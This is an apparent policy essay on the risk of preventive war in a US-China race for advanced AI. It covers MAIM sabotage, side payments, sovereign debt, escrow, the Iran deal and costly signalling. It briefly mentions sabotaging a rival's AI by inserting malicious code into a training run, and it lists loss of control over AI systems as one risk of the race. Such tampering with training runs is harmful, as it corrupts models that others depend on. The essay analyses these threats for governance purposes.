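The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, announced that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government before the public, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use.

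The episode shows how quickly AI could produce a capability that only one government knows about. A country that can read or forge protected messages gains an intelligence advantage immediately, without building any factories. Other governments can't easily tell how large the advantage is. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, but officials in Beijing can't check this and have reason to suspect that American agencies know more than the companies disclosed. A government that already feared AI might reasonably raise its estimate of what else an unreleased model could do.

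The statement also gives reasons to think the shift is modest. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American quantum-resistant standards, and both companies plan to finish moving to those standards in the first half of 2027. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) says the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Nuclear forces can also avoid depending on mathematical encryption. Fearon suggested that they combine strong encryption with random code tables printed on paper, which only the sender and receiver hold. Even a complete break of internet cryptography would not reveal the location of a submarine that was keeping silent.

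The advantage may not last long either. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third developer, perhaps in another country, could do the same. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. A short-lived advantage gives a rival less reason to attack preventively, but it also gives the country that holds it a reason to use it soon.

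### When leaders might attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, studied under what conditions governments might use force over AGI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four variables in their analysis: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well preventive action would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

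The expected shift depends on how fast AI improves and how quickly it spreads through armies and economies. If AI spreads slowly, a state that is behind has time to catch up and feels less pressure to act. That pressure is much greater if AI systems rapidly improve themselves and change the military balance soon afterwards. But very fast progress could also reduce the danger from a rival. Delaney points out that China might not notice a sudden jump in time to respond, and thinks an acceleration over months or years would give it more opportunity to act. The shift must also last. Participants in the exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential* wanted the American government to be able to judge quickly whether an AGI lead would last.

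Force would be effective only if it stopped the rival's programme for long enough to matter. AI developers currently depend on large concentrations of chips, which are vulnerable to attack, but American development is spread across many companies, and China could respond to a strike on its data centres by moving work underground. Delaney mentions subtler methods, such as inserting malicious code into a training run or merely claiming to have done so. A government that suspected a hidden flaw in its best model might hesitate to use that model for military planning.

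How much an attacker stands to lose depends heavily on the method. A missile strike on the territory of a nuclear power could start a nuclear war, while a state that launches a cyberattack might lose very little. Mueller notes that a state with almost nothing to lose from an attack may launch it even if the chance of success is tiny. Threatening to retaliate in kind may not deter the attack either, because a state that is losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own AI programme in return for equal damage to the leader's.

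Whether conflict seems inevitable depends on what the weaker side thinks the stronger side will demand. Delaney observes that the United States has sometimes overthrown governments that opposed its core interests, which gives Chinese leaders grounds for concern. But even with a decisive strategic advantage, the United States might decide that removing the Chinese government was not worth it, especially if some Chinese warheads had survived or if trade was highly profitable.

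Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve an AGI monopoly than to prevent one. The revised version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks. In most discussions of MAIM, by contrast, the state that is behind attacks. The finding makes sense if AGI has already improved the attacker's odds. A state with a monopoly would also know how powerful AGI was, while a state trying to prevent one would have to risk war based on a forecast. The finding also fits the earlier example of the declining leader.

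According to the passages Clark quotes, the risk of an attack is highest if leaders expect explosive economic growth, decisive military advantages, and rapid change that rewards the first mover for a long time. To go to war, leaders would have to believe that they were about to be at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, that force would prevent this, and that they could avoid a general war that was just as deadly. Few governments are likely to believe all of this at once. Clark infers that advisers who convince leaders that AI is extraordinarily powerful may help them prepare for it, but may also make them more willing to attack.

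Rendall and colleagues reach a similar view with a different argument. They describe three risks of an AI race: losing it, causing a war, and losing control of the AI systems. They expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. They also worry that a crisis in Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could turn into a war that neither side would have started over AI alone.

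### Whether threats of sabotage would keep the peace

Mazarr thinks MAIM would make war more likely. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so a threat to disable the whole programme is not credible. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state could also prevent an attack by reaching superintelligence before its rival acted, which gives it a reason to go faster. Each government would examine the other's programme for signs of danger and might misread them and strike.

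He also argues that the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. In Powell's terms, MAIM risks turning a problem of shifting power into a first-strike problem.

Delaney defends part of MAIM, arguing that a threat can deter without a clear threshold, as it does when Russia has to guess which incursions by its aircraft would lead NATO to shoot them down. Sabotage can also start with minor cyberattacks and escalate gradually, which would show the leader where the limits were and leave time to negotiate. China might also offer to slow its own programme. Whether MAIM works therefore depends heavily on the method of attack. Mazarr's objection about hundreds of targets applies most strongly to missile strikes and less to a campaign of small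 acts of sabotage that adds up to a long delay.

Delaney puts rough numbers on the forecast for a case in which the United States is ahead:

| Step | Probability, given the steps before it |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

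Together these give about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM slows AI development as its proponents predict. The same figures imply a 42 per cent chance of serious sabotage, and a 17 per cent chance that the United States does not back down after it. These are one analyst's judgements, but they suggest that sabotage could be fairly likely even if MAIM usually failed to keep the peace. They are consistent with Burdette and Demelash's low estimate for war, because Delaney also counts cyberattacks. Russia, which Delaney thinks cannot otherwise compete in AI, might have even more reason than China to use sabotage.

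Mazarr's alternative depends partly on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment offers one side total dominance. The December cryptography findings fit his expectation of uneven progress, since AI produced a major result in one field without a comparable jump in the ability to find submarines. They fit less well with his expectation of gradual change, because a weakness in a widely used algorithm can suddenly change what an intelligence agency can do. If such jumps become common, a government might fear the next one even if the previous one had limited effects.

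He proposes mutual promises of restraint, better intelligence about rival programmes, continued investment in AI and, above all, greater resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise favour making the AI industry harder to disrupt, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down. Burdette and Demelash recommend data centres that are dispersed, protected and able to replace one another. These measures make an attack less tempting because it is less likely to succeed.

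A leader that protects its data centres can make bargaining harder, because it removes the rival's means of stopping it without easing the rival's fear of what it will do next. The rival may attack before the protection is complete. Delaney notes that someone who wanted MAIM to work would instead recommend putting data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and leaving security weak enough for rivals to see inside. A government cannot fully pursue both policies. Protecting the forces that would retaliate after a nuclear attack causes fewer problems, because it helps each side keep what is vital to it without helping either dominate the other.

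### The record of preventive attacks

Statistical evidence supports the general theory but gives little indication of how large the effect of an AI lead would be. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson estimated how much the balance of power between pairs of states was likely to change, and found that larger expected shifts made war more likely. Expected shifts test the theory better than past ones because the theory concerns what leaders expect. However, the measure relies on ordinary indicators of military power, which would miss an advance in AI until a state had turned it into military forces.

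Attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer comparison. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, 2010) examines such attacks from 1941 to 2000, including ones that governments seriously considered but did not carry out. It finds that states were more likely to attack, or consider it, if they had previously fought the country developing the weapons, if that country was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policies. At least the last two conditions would hold if the United States were considering an attack on China, and fewer would hold if China were considering an attack on the United States.

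Unlike the United States and China, the countries whose nuclear facilities suffered such attacks, from Iraq in 1981 to Iran in 2025, did not yet have nuclear weapons. That difference matters most, but their programmes also depended on a few reactors and enrichment plants that served a narrow purpose, whereas data centres support much of a modern economy. Even against these targets, force did not always end the programme. Iraq began a larger secret effort after Israel destroyed its Osirak reactor. Governments that bombed data centres might likewise find the next ones harder to see.

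No nuclear power has launched a large preventive attack on another's homeland since the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power in 1949. That is reassuring, but 77 years is too short a record to rule out an annual risk of a few per cent. If the risk had been 3.8 per cent every year, there would still have been about a one in twenty chance of seeing no such attack. The record also comes from a period when nuclear powers seldom had reason to believe that a rival was about to make their weapons useless.

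## Payments made in advance and assets held in escrow

A *side payment* is money, technology or rights that one party gives another in exchange for accepting an agreement. A state that expects to lose power may accept a deal if the payment is large enough, but the timing also matters. If the payment is due after the balance of power has changed, the recipient has to trust a payer that no longer needs its consent. A *front-loaded transfer* arrives before the shift, so the recipient already has it when the payer's incentives change.

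### Closing the gap in the example

In the example where the rising side's chance of winning a war goes from 0.3 to 0.6, the declining side can get 11.2 by fighting at once and at most 10.88 by waiting. Paying the declining side an extra 0.32 in the first round closes that gap, and slightly more makes peace its better choice. A promise to pay the same amount in the next round would not help, because nobody could make the rising side keep it.

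The rising side has good reason to find the money. Peace gives it 9.6 from the next round onwards, worth 9.12 today, while an immediate attack would leave it with 4.8. If it borrowed the 0.32 at an interest rate equal to its discount rate, it would still have 8.80 after repaying the loan. It would prefer borrowing to war even if it had to repay fourteen times the amount. Its only difficulty is that it needs the money before it receives the gains from peace.

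### Borrowing to avoid a war

Krainin, Ramsay and Wang, in *War with Sovereign Debt*, describe a state in this position as illiquid but not insolvent. In their model, a rising state sells bonds to investors, gives the proceeds to the declining state, and repays the investors out of its later gains. In one of their examples, a war costs half of one year's benefits, and the rising state will have an even chance of winning after the shift. Fighting would then be worth about nine times as much to it as all that the two states have to divide this year. Earlier models let the rising state offer only this year's benefits, which left out most of what it could pay.

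The smallest loan that prevents war is the amount by which the two sides' claims exceed the total available. The loan must be larger if the shift in power is larger or more likely, and can be smaller if war is more destructive.

| Rising side's position after the shift | Its fallback value next round | Smallest loan that prevents war |
|---|---|---|
| Wins with probability 0.5 | 8.0 | None |
| Wins with probability 0.6 | 9.6 | 0.32 |
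| Wins with probability 0.8 | 12.8 | 3.36 |
| Takes everything without loss | 20.0 | 10.20 |

Borrowing could in principle prevent war even in the last case, because the rising side would later have far more than it owed. But investors would have to lend ten rounds' worth of everything in dispute and expect to get it back. Krainin and colleagues assume that a state repays whenever it can, because a defaulter would lose access to credit. But a state with a decisive strategic advantage might never need to borrow again, and its lenders would then have as little leverage over it as its rival.

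The loan also has to come from outside the conflict. A loan from the declining side would not help, because the rising side's promise to repay it would be no more believable than a promise to share later benefits. Krainin and colleagues show that the same problem arises if the lenders are other states that a war might eventually reach. Outside lenders would be hard to find for a bargain between the United States and China, since much of the world's capital belongs to those two countries and their allies.

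Investors also have to consider that the expected rise may never happen. Suppose they can earn a safe 5 per cent elsewhere, and the borrower can repay only if its power grows. The borrower then has to promise 2.10 for every 1 it receives if the chance of growth is one in two, and 10.50 if the chance is one in ten. The loan of 0.32 carries no such risk, because the rising side could still secure 4.8 if its power stayed the same. A loan of 10.20 would be far more than it could repay in that case.

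An unlikely but extreme shift is therefore more dangerous than a likely, moderate one with the same expected size. The declining side needs the same compensation in both cases, but that compensation is harder to finance on the market when the shift is extreme. Krainin and colleagues compare a nuclear weapons programme, which may fail but would change a great deal if it succeeded, with an ordinary purchase of arms. A project to build superintelligence looks more like the nuclear programme.

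High interest rates have a similar effect because they make the rising state less willing to borrow and investors less willing to lend to it. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022), the published version of this research, reports supporting evidence from pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992. The working paper also mentions that American lending to Europe fell from $598 million in 1928 to $142 million in 1929, but it doesn't claim that this explains the Second World War. A war in one region could raise interest rates and so make it harder to prevent a war in another.

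Direct evidence is hard to find because governments borrow for many reasons and rarely say that a loan is meant to buy peace. Even a loan for roads may free tax revenue for a concession to a rival. Krainin and colleagues acknowledge that a rising power that is in debt and at peace, such as China, is not very convincing evidence for their theory.

Borrowing can also make war more likely if the money pays for weapons. *Borrowed Power* (Slantchev 2012) models states that take on debts they could not sustain in peacetime. A government is more likely to default if it loses a war than if it wins or stays at peace. It therefore expects to repay more under peace than if it fights, which makes peace less attractive. Krainin and colleagues cite later research in which states were unlikely to default after a defeat, which would weaken this effect. Even so, access to credit makes peace easier only if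 the money goes to the other side.

### Payments that compensate and payments that change the balance

Money, company shares and medicines compensate a declining side for its loss of power without making it much stronger. Chips, access to advanced models and technical know-how can reduce the shift in power. In the example, each percentage-point cut in the rising side's future chance of winning is worth 0.152 to the declining side. A transfer that kept that chance just below 58 per cent instead of 60 would therefore be worth as much to the declining side as the payment of 0.32.

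A transfer of power also helps the recipient protect whatever else it has received, but it reduces the danger only if the recipient is the declining side. Sharing some of the leader's technology with the rival slows the shift in power if the leader is pulling ahead, but speeds it up if the rival is catching up. In the second case, a leader that gives the rival chips in exchange for signing an agreement could create the problem it was trying to avoid. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), raises the related concern that a lagging state that receives AI technology may decide it can now win a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

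The two kinds of payment overlap, because a government can buy chips with money, and receiving medicines may free up money for its army. A leader could give cash and restrict how the recipient spent it, but the recipient would value the cash less.

Payments also differ in how easily the payer can take them back. A company can withdraw access to cloud computing at any time, which Dennis and colleagues count as an advantage for the provider. For a rival, this makes the access little better than a promise. The provider cannot take back model weights it has published or knowledge it has taught to foreign engineers. Similarly, a country that receives medicines under a supply contract still depends on the supplier, unless it also gets a working factory and the knowledge to run it.

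Company shares are useful because their current price already reflects the profits that investors expect later. A rising side that hands over shares is giving away part of its future growth immediately, much as it would by borrowing. This matters most if AI greatly increases the total benefits to be divided. When the benefits in the example tripled after the first round, the gap grew to 1.84, almost twice what the two sides had to divide in that round. Few governments could pay that much out of current income.

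### Proposals for sharing the gains from AI

Most plans for sharing the gains from AI are designed to reduce inequality or help poorer countries, not to reassure a rival government. They have obvious weaknesses as payments made in advance.

Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2019, AI companies would promise to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold. According to Dennis and colleagues, the threshold might be a tangible fraction of the world's economic output, and a trust or an international body could distribute the money. Companies would sign before they made such profits, while the promise still seemed cheap. But they would pay only after AI had made them enormously rich, and by then the balance of power would probably have shifted too. A court could enforce a binding pledge against a company, but it could not stop the company's home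 government from changing the law.

OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, which capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to a nonprofit. Dennis and colleagues noted reports that the company planned to drop the cap to attract investors. It did so in October 2025, before the profits had arrived, and the nonprofit instead received a stake of about 26 per cent, which may prove very valuable.

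Dennis and colleagues discuss a wider range of options. Governments and companies could share the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or the financial proceeds. They could send the money through larger aid budgets or an international fund. A public body could also buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad, so its payments would grow with the industry.

The GovAI report briefly considers payments to competitors. If the United States became extremely dominant in AI, it might offer them limited, conditional benefits to show that it would respect their basic economic and security interests. The report acknowledges that this would be politically harder than aid to poorer countries. The benefits would also start only once the United States was dominant, when a rival could no longer do much if they stopped. Dennis and colleagues warn that a recipient that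 had planned around the benefits could end up more vulnerable than before.

The record of foreign aid gives a rival little reassurance. In 2023, only five of 31 donors exceeded the United Nations target of spending 0.7 per cent of national income on aid. Existing efforts on AI are also very small. An American partnership on AI for developing countries pledged $100 million, about a tenth of what the computing for a single training run might cost by 2027. In December 2025, *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) still found no systematic mechanisms for making AI's benefits widely available.

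Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that corporations develop AGI under rules set by a government, while people and governments around the world buy shares in those corporations. The plan includes stronger corporate governance and protection against expropriation. Bostrom calls the present situation an "imperfect and partial approximation" of this model. He offers the model as an option to compare with others, without great confidence in it.

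The timing is better here, because a rival can buy shares before the leader pulls further ahead. A rival that pays the market price gets no compensation, but it does get a form of insurance, since its shares gain value if the leader's AI succeeds beyond expectations. The leader could provide real compensation by giving shares away or selling them cheaply. In either case, the shares depend on the law of the company's home country. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, and Chinese officials would have to expect that their shares in American companies could also be frozen in a crisis.

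| Proposal | Who pays | When | In what | Who could cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | AI companies | After profits pass a high threshold | Cash | The companies' home government, or the companies if the pledge is not binding |
| Shared resources and access | Governments and AI companies | From now on, for as long as the payer continues | Chips, cloud computing, models, training | The payer, except for what it has already delivered |
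| Shared proceeds | Taxpayers and AI companies | As revenue comes in | Cash or dividends | Each contributing government |
| Open Global Investment | Foreign investors buy their own shares | Purchase now, returns later | Company shares | The host government, through seizure, taxes or sanctions |

None of these plans would give a rival a large payment before power shifts. A government could adapt some of them to do this, for example by giving a rival a block of shares when the two sign an agreement.

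### Why a recipient might take the money and attack

Paying everything in advance is risky for the payer because the recipient can still attack just before the balance changes, as the declining leader could in the earlier example. Here the attack is worth 0.95 × 11.2 = 10.64 today, while keeping the peace would bring at most a further 9.88. The recipient keeps the payment either way, so the payment does not affect its decision.

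The payer could instead withhold an amount worth 0.76 today and hand it over after the shift if there had been no attack. That would make peace as good as attacking, but the payer would then be the stronger side and could keep the money. Payment in stages therefore brings back the original problem. It works better if power also shifts in stages, because each side risks only one instalment at a time, but there is no time for instalments if a single breakthrough changes the balance.

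A neutral third party could hold the money. Suppose the rising side deposits 0.76 before the shift, and the holder releases it to the declining side afterwards if there has been no attack. The declining side gets 1 from the first round, 9.88 from later rounds and 0.76 from the deposit, for a total of 11.64. That equals what it could get by taking the first round's benefits and attacking late, and exceeds the 11.2 from attacking at once. With a slightly larger deposit, it would strictly prefer peace. The rising side would keep about 8.36, far more than the 4.8 it could expect from an attack.

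### Escrow as a guarantee of the leader's restraint

An *escrow* is an arrangement in which a third party holds assets that their owner forfeits by breaking an agreement. Patell and Guest propose using one to restrain a United States that has gained a decisive advantage. The United States would deposit money or other assets and recover them only if it kept its commitments. In their formal model, the deposit must be worth at least as much as an aggressive government would gain by using its advantage. Restrained and aggressive governments would both make the deposit, so other countries could not tell from it which kind was in office, but neither kind would then gain by breaking the agreement.

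Suppose the two sides in the running example have agreed on a permanent split that leaves the rising side 40 per cent, which is worth 8. Once its chance of winning reaches 0.6, it can secure 9.6, so it gains 1.6 by breaking the agreement, and a slightly larger deposit would deter it. If it could take everything without loss, the deposit would have to exceed 12. If nuclear weapons let each side protect 40 per cent of the total, as in the earlier example, a deposit of just over 4 would be enough. Escrow is therefore much more practical if a lead in AI does not overcome nuclear deterrence.

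The release date is a problem because the United States could recover its deposit and attack the next day. Patell and Guest suggest an asset that could remain in escrow indefinitely while its owner kept using it. The United States could house a large number of AI chips in a country over which it had little control, and use them remotely to train and run models. If the United States broke its commitments, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Alternatively, the holder could keep the deposit until long after the United States reached some level of AI capability. Its rivals would then have a period of relative safety in which to negotiate or catch up.

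Keeping chips abroad would also create risks for their owner. The host might try to copy the models running on them, or threaten to cut off access during an unrelated dispute. The United States would therefore want a friendly host, but China would doubt that a friendly host would act against American wishes. A country that both sides trusted would also need enough electricity for very large data centres.

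The deposit must be large enough to deter an aggressive government but small enough for the United States to accept. Economic growth from AI makes this harder. If the benefits in the example tripled, the gain from breaking the agreement would rise from 1.6 to 4.8, and a fixed deposit of 2 would no longer deter a breach. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the American economy grows. More speculatively, they mention assets that AI could not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. Chips, by contrast, lose value with each new generation, so the United States would have to keep replacing those held abroad to maintain the same deterrent.

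A sufficiently powerful United States might also take the deposit back by force. Destroying the assets as soon as an attack began would make this harder, because the United States would then have to strike its rival and the escrow at the same time. But the holder might hesitate, because destroying the chips once the United States had won would bring retaliation without undoing the attack. If there were only an even chance that the holder would act, the deposit in the example would have to be worth more than 3.2 instead of 1.6. An automatic penalty would not rely on the holder's willingness to act, but it would add technical risks.

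The holder must also judge who broke the agreement. In the formal model, the United States loses its deposit if its rival attacks first. A real agreement with that rule would punish the victim and make an attack more tempting, so the holder would have to establish who started the conflict. This could be very difficult if it began with covert sabotage. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such a loss of sovereignty today. They present escrow as something to study in case the risk of preventive war becomes much greater.

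### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran combined irreversible steps, immediate payments and promises of future benefits. Iran was much weaker than the United States, but its nuclear programme could have given it a weapon that changed the regional balance. It agreed to limit that programme in return for sanctions relief. Iran was therefore in a similar position to a rival that accepts a limit on its power and then cannot enforce the compensation.

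Iran had to act first. It shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia, removed about two thirds of its installed centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), and filled the core of its reactor at Arak with concrete. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirmed these steps in January 2016, and the main nuclear sanctions ended the same day. Iran then regained access to funds that had been frozen abroad. The US Treasury estimated that Iran could freely use about $50 billion of them. But most of the benefit was to come later from oil sales, banking and foreign investment, which depended on successive American presidents continuing to waive sanctions.

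President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018, although IAEA inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its main limits. The United States could not recover the money Iran had already received, but it could stop the future benefits. Its sanctions also drove away European companies whose governments still supported the deal. Iran could respond because it had kept its scientists and put many of its centrifuges into storage. It began to exceed the limits in 2019, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the level needed for weapons.

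American opponents of the deal saw the opposite problem. Iran had received money early and could spend it on missiles or armed groups abroad, while important limits on its nuclear programme would expire after ten or fifteen years. The opponents feared that Iran would wait for the limits to expire and then legally build up its nuclear capacity. Both governments could therefore argue that the timing favoured the other.

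The Iran nuclear deal included a procedure for penalising Iran if it broke the terms, but no similar procedure for penalising the United States if it left. As Patell and Guest describe, any participant could report serious non-compliance to the UN Security Council, and the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning. The Trump administration tried to use the procedure in 2020, but most of the Council rejected the attempt because the United States had already left the deal. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure in August 2025, less than two months before it was due to expire. UN sanctions returned at the end of September, although Russia and China disputed their validity.

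A separate episode shows that the reliability of escrow depends heavily on who holds the money. In September 2023, as part of a prisoner exchange, $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue moved from South Korea to restricted accounts in Qatar. After Hamas attacked Israel the following month, American officials said that the United States and Qatar had agreed to stop Iran from using the money. Qatar hosts a large American air base and was never likely to defy the United States on Iran's behalf.

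The dispute had led to military force before UN sanctions returned. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and military sites in June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities later that month. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a larger war against Iran.

The cancelled benefits help explain why Iran stopped observing the limits, but they do not fully explain the war. Israel had opposed the deal from the start, and Iran's missiles and support for armed groups were never part of it. The fighting that followed the Hamas attack weakened Iran's allies and may have made attacking Iran look less dangerous. It is uncertain whether the agreement would have prevented war if the United States had stayed in it. The main limit on the number of centrifuges was due to lapse around the start of 2026, and governments that feared Iran's growing capacity would then have faced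 the same decision again.

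## Unilateral restraint as reassurance from the leader

Escrow requires a third party, and a side payment requires a recipient that accepts the terms. But a leader that is pulling ahead can try to reassure its rival on its own, by giving something up or by making its future strength harder to misuse. The rival then has to judge what the act reveals about the leader's intentions. Words alone prove little, because a government that planned to exploit its advantage would also claim to be harmless. A *costly signal* is an act whose sacrifice or risk gives others reason to believe something about the actor's intentions.

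### When a costly act reassures

The political scientist Andrew Kydd set out the main theory of reassurance in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his account, a trustworthy state prefers cooperating to exploiting a partner that cooperates, while an untrustworthy state prefers the opposite. Neither side can observe which kind it faces, so each cooperates only if it thinks the other is likely enough to be trustworthy. A trustworthy state can make the other side more confident of this by doing something that an untrustworthy state would not do because it would lose too much.

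Suppose a state could withdraw its tanks from a border, and its neighbour's trust would be worth 3 to it. By withdrawing, it loses 1 if it only wants security, but 6 if it is planning an invasion, because it needs the tanks there. Only the peaceful state will withdraw, so the neighbour can infer from a withdrawal that the state is peaceful. If the state instead tried to prove its sincerity by destroying gold worth 2, the neighbour would learn nothing, because an aggressive state would be equally willing to do so.

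In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon further distinguished *sinking costs* from *tying hands*. A state that sinks costs takes a loss at once, whatever it does later, while one that ties its hands suffers a loss, such as the embarrassment of abandoning a public promise, only if it breaks its word. Fearon was writing about threats, where a government wants to show that it would fight. In his model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely once a crisis begins.

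### A restrained or aggressive leader

Patell and Guest reverse Fearon's model so that the leader tries to show that it will not use its power. Only the leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. It first sends a signal. After seeing it, the rival either attacks, which ends the game, or waits. If the rival waits, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

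Suppose that an attack reduces each side's payoff by 2, that being dominated reduces the rival's by 10, and that dominance is worth 8 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. The following outcomes exclude any losses from signaling.

| | Rival attacks | Rival waits, leader holds back | Rival waits, leader exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained leader | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Aggressive leader | −2 | 0 | 8 |
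| Rival | −2 | 0 | −10 |

Sunk costs cannot distinguish a restrained leader from an aggressive one. A restrained leader would spend up to 2 to avoid an attack. An aggressive one would spend up to 10, because avoiding the attack saves it 2 and lets it go on to gain 8. An aggressive leader would therefore accept any expense that a restrained one would. Costs the leader will pay later regardless of its behaviour, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, fail for the same reason. Withdrawing the tanks worked only because the invader lost more by it than the peaceful state did.

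Tying hands can work only if the penalty for breaking the pledge is large. If the penalty is 5, an aggressive leader still comes out 3 ahead by breaking its word. If it is 8 or more, even an aggressive leader holds back. As with escrow, both kinds of leader would then make the pledge, and the rival would no longer need to know which kind it faced.

Patell and Guest also find a special case in which a pledge does reveal the leader's intentions. An aggressive leader might fear that if it leaves its advantage unused, the rival will catch up and become dangerous. Suppose it expects to lose 3 that way and faces a penalty of 11 for breaking a pledge. It would then rather be attacked now, losing 2, than make the pledge and lose 3 either way. Its refusal to pledge reveals that it is aggressive, and the rival attacks. Sunk costs do not reveal the leader's intentions even when an aggressive leader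 has such fears, because any sunk cost large enough to deter it would also deter a restrained leader.

### How much the rival has to believe

The rival need not be certain that the leader is restrained to hold off from attacking. Without a binding pledge, the rival loses 10 if it waits and the leader turns out to be aggressive, and it loses 2 if it attacks, whatever the leader's type. It therefore attacks only if it thinks the chance of an aggressive leader is above 2/10, or 20 per cent. A signal that lowered its estimate from 30 per cent to 15 per cent would prevent a war.

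Such a signal can work even if many aggressive governments would also send it. Suppose the rival initially sees a 30 per cent chance that the leader is aggressive, and the leader then sends a signal that 90 per cent of restrained governments would send but only 50 per cent of aggressive ones would. The rival's estimate falls to about 19 per cent, just low enough for it to wait. In the formal game, an aggressive leader would always copy the signal, but a real government may fail to do so. An aggressive president may have supporters who hate concessions, or may not realise that the rival is considering an attack.

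The 20 per cent threshold is also based on the assumption that the leader is certain to gain a decisive advantage and that an attack is certain to prevent this. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt whether AI can provide such an advantage, and whether the United States is on track to get it. These doubts make restraint much easier to demonstrate.

| What the rival believes | Estimate of an aggressive leader above which it attacks |
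|---|---|
| The leader will gain the advantage, and an attack will stop it | 20% |
| The leader will gain the advantage, and an attack has an even chance of stopping it | 40% |
| The leader has a 30% chance of gaining the advantage, and an attack will stop it | 67% |

A signal that lowered the rival's estimate from 80 per cent to 60 would be enough in the last case but would achieve nothing in the first. Reassurance is therefore most useful early, before anyone knows whether a decisive advantage is possible, and least useful once the leader is visibly close to it.

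The rival also has to predict how the leader will behave once it has the advantage, and a restrained government may have become aggressive by then. Patell and Guest show that even a rival that is sure of the leader's present intentions will attack if it thinks the chance of such a change is above the same 20 per cent. If the chance were 5 per cent a year, the cumulative chance would be about 19 per cent after four years and 23 per cent after five, so even a perfectly convincing signal would lose its effect after little more than one presidential term.

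That calculation treats the risk as constant, but the risk may rise as the leader gets closer to dominance. Nobody in government has experience of such power, so a rival may assume the worst about how officials would use it. Repeated meetings between governments can help by giving the rival regular evidence about whether the leader's aims have changed.

### Promises that would hurt to break

The simplest way for a leading country to bind itself is to promise publicly not to threaten other countries' survival. If the United States broke such a promise, voters might punish the president and other governments might stop trusting American commitments. Political scientists call these penalties *audience costs*.

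Patell and Guest cite *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro (2021), for the finding that a reputation for restraint makes a state's reassurances more credible. They also cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025), which concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible. But experiments of this kind usually measure how a described event changes people's opinions. For a leader's pledge to be credible, the penalty for breaking it must outweigh the value of dominating another great power, which is a much harder condition to meet.

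Patell and Guest doubt that audience costs could be that large. American voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary, especially if the United States had gained from it. Foreign governments normally punish a breach by refusing to cooperate later, but a dominant state might no longer need their cooperation. Some audience costs would remain, since a country may prefer being a widely admired leader to being a feared one, but Patell and Guest think these costs are probably too small to make a promise credible on their own.

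They suggest adding legal and institutional obstacles. Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike or any covert action that amounts to the use of force. It could also end the practice of telling only a few members of Congress about the most secret weapons programmes, at least for weapons developed with AI. The president could adopt a policy against first strikes and appoint officials with a record of restraint.

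The wording of such laws would matter. One earlier war powers bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. An attack by autonomous systems might fall outside that definition, because it could be over in hours and involve no soldiers. None of the reform bills that Patell and Guest discuss became law, and the Trump administration maintained that it did not need congressional approval to bomb Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025. A rival would reasonably give such precedents more weight than a new promise.

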